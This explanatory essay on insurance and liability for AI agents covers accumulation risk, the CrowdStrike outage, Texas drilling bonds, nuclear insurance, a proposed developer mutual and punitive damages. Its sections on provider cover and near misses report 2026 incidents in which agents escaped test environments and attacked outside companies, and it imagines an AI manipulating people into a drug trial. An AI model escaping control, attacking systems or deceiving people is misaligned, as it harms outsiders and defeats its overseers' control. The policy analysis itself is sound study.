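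Many software companies keep a second provider ready in case their main one fails, and providers offer several models that may fail in different ways. These backups work best in an outage, because an agent that gets no answer can switch automatically. They help less when the model keeps answering but its answers get worse. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a widely used model, excessively flattering, and took about a week to withdraw it. If a model's fault were less obvious, an agent would keep using it instead of switching to a backup.

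Agents can also fail together because they use the same software. A flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce product could have leaked customer records from every agent built on it. A managed operator creates the same problem on a smaller scale. If it runs agents for 30 clients with one set of permissions, one wrong setting exposes all 30, even if they use different models.

Some shared causes lie outside the technology. A court ruling that makes deployers liable for a new kind of harm can suddenly raise claims across an insurer's whole business. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. Agents from different companies may also set off chain reactions among themselves, as trading programs have done in sudden market crashes. Trout and colleagues guess that at most fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

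Researchers have demonstrated hidden instructions that spread from agent to agent, but no such attack had caused a major loss when the report appeared in July 2026. Rapid updates may remove a flaw within months, but they can also deliver a new one to everyone at once.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The best precedent is CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, over which Delta is suing the company. The Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, suffered an estimated $5.4 billion in direct losses, excluding Microsoft's, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). The update disrupted one in four of these companies, including every airline on the list, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). By comparison, a hypothetical fault that hits 40 percent of retailers is not far-fetched.

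Losses from the CrowdStrike disruption averaged $44 million per affected company, but ranged from $6 million in manufacturing to $143 million for airlines. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* gives Parametrix's industry totals as $1.94 billion in health care, $1.15 billion in finance and $0.86 billion in air travel. Delta put its loss at $500 million after fuel savings, which would be more than half of the air travel total.

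Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud failures, published its estimate five days after the outage, based on a model rather than settled claims. It expected insurers to pay only 10 to 20 percent of the losses, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because many policies had large deductibles and low limits. Gorelick (2024) reports that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and the analytics firm CyberCube also expected most of the damage to be uninsured.

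Trout cites a range of $400 million to $1.5 billion for insured losses from the outage. Trout also notes that premiums did not rise much afterwards and takes this as a sign that insurers had priced such events correctly. But even $1.5 billion is less than a tenth of the roughly $16 billion that cyber insurers now collect in premiums worldwide each year. Insurers came through the outage comfortably in large part because their customers bore most of the losses, and more generous policies would have left insurers with a larger share.

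Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) suggests that insurers seek customers in industries that rely on different technology suppliers. Software companies other than Microsoft, for example, suffered less than average from the CrowdStrike outage. This advice is harder to follow when insuring AI agents, because companies in every industry buy from the same few model providers.

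### Who bears what insurers will not

Insurers control accumulation risk in AI policies mainly by keeping limits in the tens of millions of dollars and excluding large failures at model providers. Trout and colleagues call these tools blunt but effective, and recommend the exclusion for now because no single deployer can control a provider's failure. Insurers are discussing similar terms for cyber policies. An executive at Verisk told Claims Journal that one concern is that a single model or platform could contribute to losses at many organisations at once.

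An insurer can instead pass part of the risk to a reinsurer, which can take it on because it insures many unrelated disasters, such as storms in Florida and earthquakes in Japan. This works poorly for AI failures because insurers in both places may have customers that use the same model.

In a catastrophe bond, investors put money into an account and receive interest, but the insurer takes the money if a specified disaster occurs. Because the money is already in the account, the insurer does not have to worry about whether investors can pay. But tying it up is expensive, and such bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. Investors would also want to know how likely the disaster is, and AI companies know far more about that than investors do.

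The table shows who would pay if 4,000 retailers each lost $1 million and the insurer had $1 billion available for claims. It leaves out the cost of each protection.

| Insurer's protection | Insurer pays | Reinsurers or investors pay | Retailers and their customers bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion, then fails | $0 | $3 billion |
| A $75,000 sublimit for shared failures | $300 million | $0 | $3.7 billion |
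| Exclusion for provider failures | $0 | $0 | $4 billion |
| $1 billion of reinsurance | $1 billion, then fails | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| The same reinsurance and a $500 million bond | $1 billion, then fails | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

The exclusion keeps the insurer in business but leaves the retailers with the largest loss. That gives them a good reason to keep backups that no agent can reach, whichever model they use. But they cannot test a model update before it arrives or make the provider release it slowly. The provider can do both, so it is best placed to prevent the loss, but its standard contracts limit its liability to a year's fees.

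### The model providers' own cover

Contracts with customers do not protect a provider whose agents harm strangers. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had left controlled test environments and attacked outside companies without direct human instruction, Claims Journal reported in August. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face. The incidents caused no reported damage.

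If an AI agent escaped during testing and caused damage, it is unclear which of its provider's insurance policies would pay. Professional liability insurance covers claims from clients, but an agent in testing has no clients. General liability insurance does not usually cover damage to data. According to Trout, when someone sues a developer over what its agent did, cyber policies pay only in unusual cases. Policies also almost always exclude nuclear harm, the failure of critical infrastructure and acts resembling war, so the worst outcomes of an escape would probably be uninsured.

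In January 2026 Trout wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic already could not buy enough insurance, and that insurers were reluctant to cover their multibillion-dollar lawsuits. That account is secondhand and gives no policy limits. Trout estimates that a company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover from commercial insurers, with single policies in the low billions. Some younger developers, unlike Google and Microsoft, probably could not pay a $20 billion judgment themselves.

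Google and Microsoft already insure some of their own risks through captives, which are insurers they own, so the loss stays within the corporate group. A captive therefore leaves its owner's incentives to avoid losses unchanged. If a company's managers underestimate a danger because they are racing a competitor, a captive that answers to them is unlikely to stop them.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

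Governments can force firms to arrange in advance to pay for harm they may cause. The best evidence on whether this makes firms more careful comes from oil and gas. In Texas, thousands of small producers could leave polluting wells behind and avoid paying for them by going bankrupt. In 2001 the state required all of these producers to have a bond.

Most producers bought a surety bond, in which another company promises to pay the state if the producer leaves environmental costs unpaid. The bond company then tries to recover the money from the producer. A surety bond creates less moral hazard than ordinary liability insurance because the producer must still repay whatever it can.

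Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects using its staggered start. From January 2002, each producer had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence. Renewal dates depended on when the firm had first applied, and producers could not move them. A firm due in December 2001 therefore had almost another year without a bond, while a similar firm due in January had to buy one immediately.

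An earlier version, Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, reports that the requirement made about 6 percent of producers leave the industry, on top of the roughly 9 percent that would normally have left that year. The exit rate rose by about 12 percentage points among the smallest two fifths of firms but did not rise among the largest fifth. The extra departures began in January 2002 and stopped twelve months later, when every firm had passed its renewal date, so a general downturn is an unlikely explanation.

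The firms that left were more likely to have poor environmental records. The smallest 80 percent of those that stayed cut their oil production by about 4 percent on average. Well blowouts, abandoned wells and breaches of water-protection rules also became less common. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that these breaches fell among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones. This difference makes it less likely that some other change in Texas explains the improvement. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

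The bonds were cheap for safe firms. A producer with up to ten wells could cover them all with a $25,000 bond. A low-risk firm typically paid 2 percent of that, or $500, a year, but a firm that looked risky might pay 15 percent, or $3,750, and have to provide collateral.

A similar rule could work for small agent vendors. The start-up with $400,000 in assets chose to leave a 12.5 percent risk of a $1 million loss. If it had to buy a bond for the other $600,000, the bond company would expect to pay $75,000 a year at that level of care, but only $30,000 if the start-up took the efficient level of care. With a fairly priced bond, being careful would save the start-up $29,200 a year, provided that the bond company could check its precautions. But its total costs would still be $45,800 a year higher than without the bond, so a start-up whose annual profit without the bond was less than that would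 close.

The Texas rule also had gaps. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue American oil and gas wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. Transferred wells produce about as much as similar wells in later years, but their owners are less likely to plug them. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School, plugging a typical well costs $22,000 to $180,000, and the guarantees states require are often too small to make firms do it. The $25,000 Texas bond could cover ten wells. A large AI company could likewise leave its riskiest uses to small vendors, so a bond requirement would have to apply to the activity as well as the company.

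### How nuclear power is insured

The Texas evidence concerns common accidents at many small firms. The nuclear industry is a closer match for a few companies that could each cause a disaster. In the United States, insurers pool capital in American Nuclear Insurers, which covers harm to outsiders. The power companies insure their own plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders.

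American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and charges less to plants that its engineers rate as safer. In the care model, this raises *t*. The insurer can monitor plants this closely because it has few customers, each of which could cost it a great deal.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the nuclear industry's liability. According to Trout and colleagues, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million after an accident, and the industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion. They describe the government as the third layer, although the act sets no government money aside and only commits Congress to consider what further compensation is needed. Every reactor owner may have to contribute after an accident at someone else's plant, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants.

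Trout argues that insurers understood nuclear risk early. In the 1970s they estimated the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, which proved roughly right. A government report at the time estimated it at one in 20,000. Insurers may have chosen a high figure out of caution, though, since underestimating a disaster costs them much more than losing a customer.

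Serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than 90 percent, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. Government regulators also inspected the same plants and tightened their rules during those decades, so the decline does not measure how much insurers contributed. Inspections would also be less useful to an AI insurer, because models change much faster than reactors.

### A mandate and a mutual for AI developers

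Trout, who works for AIUC, wants governments to require insurance for a small part of the AI industry, and compares two versions of this requirement.

| | The version Trout rejects | The version Trout proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| What they must cover | A wide range of harms, many of them small | Specific catastrophes |
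| Minimum limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may remove catastrophes | Insurers may not exclude dangers such as infrastructure failure or biological weapons |
| Pure captives | Allowed | Banned |

Trout expects the broad version to achieve little, because insurers would spread their attention over many small accidents while the largest developers insured themselves. The narrow version would force somebody with billions of dollars at stake to study the worst dangers.

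Ordinary insurers might not sell the required policies. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, and that cover would probably become unavailable well below $2 billion. At 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. If the true yearly chance of a full claim were 1 percent, expected claims would be $20 million a year, so most of the price would compensate the insurer for its uncertainty and the capital it had to hold.

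Trout would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them and could borrow their engineers, who know the technology better than any insurer. If the developers refused, the government could make insurers cover them through a joint pool at a higher price.

Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent yearly chance of a $2 billion loss, so their expected losses total $100 million a year. If they contributed that amount to a mutual each year, a single disaster would use up 20 years of contributions. The mutual would need a large reserve at the start, or the right to collect $400 million from each member afterwards.

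The mutual would also get limited benefit from pooling. With five members, the standard deviation of the average loss is 0.45s even if their losses are unrelated. If r is 0.3, because the companies' models often share weaknesses, the standard deviation is 0.66s. Trout accepts that pooling does little for such risks and defends the mutual mainly as a way to prevent disasters.

The case is stronger for prevention. A research programme that cost $30 million a year and halved every member's risk would save one developer only $10 million, but it would save the five together $50 million. The members would also have reason to inspect one another. If they shared losses equally and one skipped a $1 million precaution that would prevent $4 million of expected losses, the other four would bear $3.2 million of those losses. The developer that skipped it would bear only $800,000, which is less than the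 precaution costs, so it would skip the precaution unless there were inspections or a higher premium for carelessness.

### Objections to the mutual

Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Trout argues that an insurer can still require precautions, and that even a crude premium discourages reckless expansion. Both points have some force, but an insurer that does not know which safeguards prevent a catastrophe may require the wrong ones. Cyber insurers took about 20 years to agree on a short list of safeguards, even though they had thousands of incidents to learn from.

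The mandate could also protect established developers from competition, because a newcomer might have to pay $200 million a year for insurance before selling its first advanced model. Trout suggests tying the required cover to a developer's activity, and argues that banning captives would help smaller companies, which could otherwise lack affordable cover while their largest rivals insured themselves. American law would stop the mutual from arbitrarily refusing a new member, but the mutual might still set safety standards that suit its existing members' models.

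Capture by the members is the most serious danger. Trout points out that no single member would control the board, but all of them might prefer low premiums and easy inspections. They might also prefer a low legal standard, because under a fault-based rule courts often judge a company by what its industry usually does. An insurer that covers the whole industry could therefore reduce claims by keeping usual practice undemanding. Trout concedes that it might oppose members who wanted to raise the standard. Trout's remedy is strict liability, under which a low standard would not reduce what the mutual owes.

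The mandate also applies to large firms, for which the evidence that it would increase care is weakest. In Texas, compulsory bonds changed the behaviour of small firms but did almost nothing to large ones, which could already pay for their accidents. Google doesn't lack money either, so an AI mandate would make it more careful only by correcting something else, such as optimism or competitive pressure. Trout believes both are strong among AI developers, but no study has measured either in this industry or how far insurance would correct them.

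### Punitive damages for near misses

Even a $2 billion policy would be tiny beside the worst outcomes that AI developers warn about. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company pays nothing more for a larger one. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes charging companies for taking the risk instead of waiting for the disaster. Weil has also written about AI insurance with people from the industry, including the AIUC team.

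Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some participants suffer serious side effects and sue. The developer would pay for their injuries, plus punitive damages, an extra sum that reflects how much more harm the same deceptive behaviour might have done elsewhere. Weil would combine this with strict liability, because the industry's best practices may be inadequate.

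The scheme depends on how many smaller accidents occur for each catastrophe. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000, punitive damages can account for a catastrophe up to 1,000 times as large as the greatest insurable loss. With Trout's $20 billion ceiling, that would be $20 trillion. If there are only ten, the figure is $200 billion, far less than a severe pandemic costs. Weil acknowledges that a system that behaved well until it could do enormous harm might give no warning.

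The 2026 escapes look like the near misses Weil has in mind, but his proposal would be hard to apply to them. It adds punitive damages to a claim for actual harm, and without damage there was little for a victim to claim. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta might also have disclosed less if each escape could have cost them billions of dollars, so the proposal would need strict reporting rules.

Weil and Trout also disagree about capping liability. Weil objects that the Price-Anderson cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. An industry that could cause $100 billion of harm but owes at most $13.5 billion has less reason to prevent the largest accidents. Trout is more willing to accept a high cap because it makes insurance easier to supply, and doubts that developers or insurers would do much more for safety if their potential liability rose further. Unlimited punitive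 damages would be hard for insurers to price because they would depend on a court's estimate of a disaster that never happened.

### When the government pays

Governments often end up paying for disasters whether or not they have promised to. Insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it, as Trout recounts. Banks required such cover for many loans, so large construction projects stopped, and airlines were grounded until the government stepped in. If insurers suddenly excluded AI from their policies after a catastrophe, companies could similarly be forced to stop using agents, even those that had caused no harm.

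A public backstop, in which the government agrees beforehand to pay losses above some amount, could prevent such a freeze, but it would give developers and insurers less reason to avoid the largest losses. Trout and colleagues describe the American terrorism programme as a subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. America's oil spill fund has a related weakness, because it charges a fixed tax on each barrel, so careless companies pay the same rate as careful ones.

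Without a formal backstop, companies may still expect the government to rescue them. Agreeing to one in advance at least lets the government demand something in return, such as security rules, disclosure or a yearly payment. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) questions whether taxpayers should support a private technology whose public benefit is less clear than that of vaccines or energy. Tran also points out that harm from AI may cross borders, so the people injured may live in a country whose government never agreed to pay.

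If each developer's payment rose with its risk, developers would still have some reason to take care, but the government would need to estimate that risk. It has some information that private insurers lack, because its security agencies can run classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or break into computer systems. Trout and colleagues suggest giving insurers summary scores from these tests, which would let them charge more for a dangerous model without learning how to misuse it.
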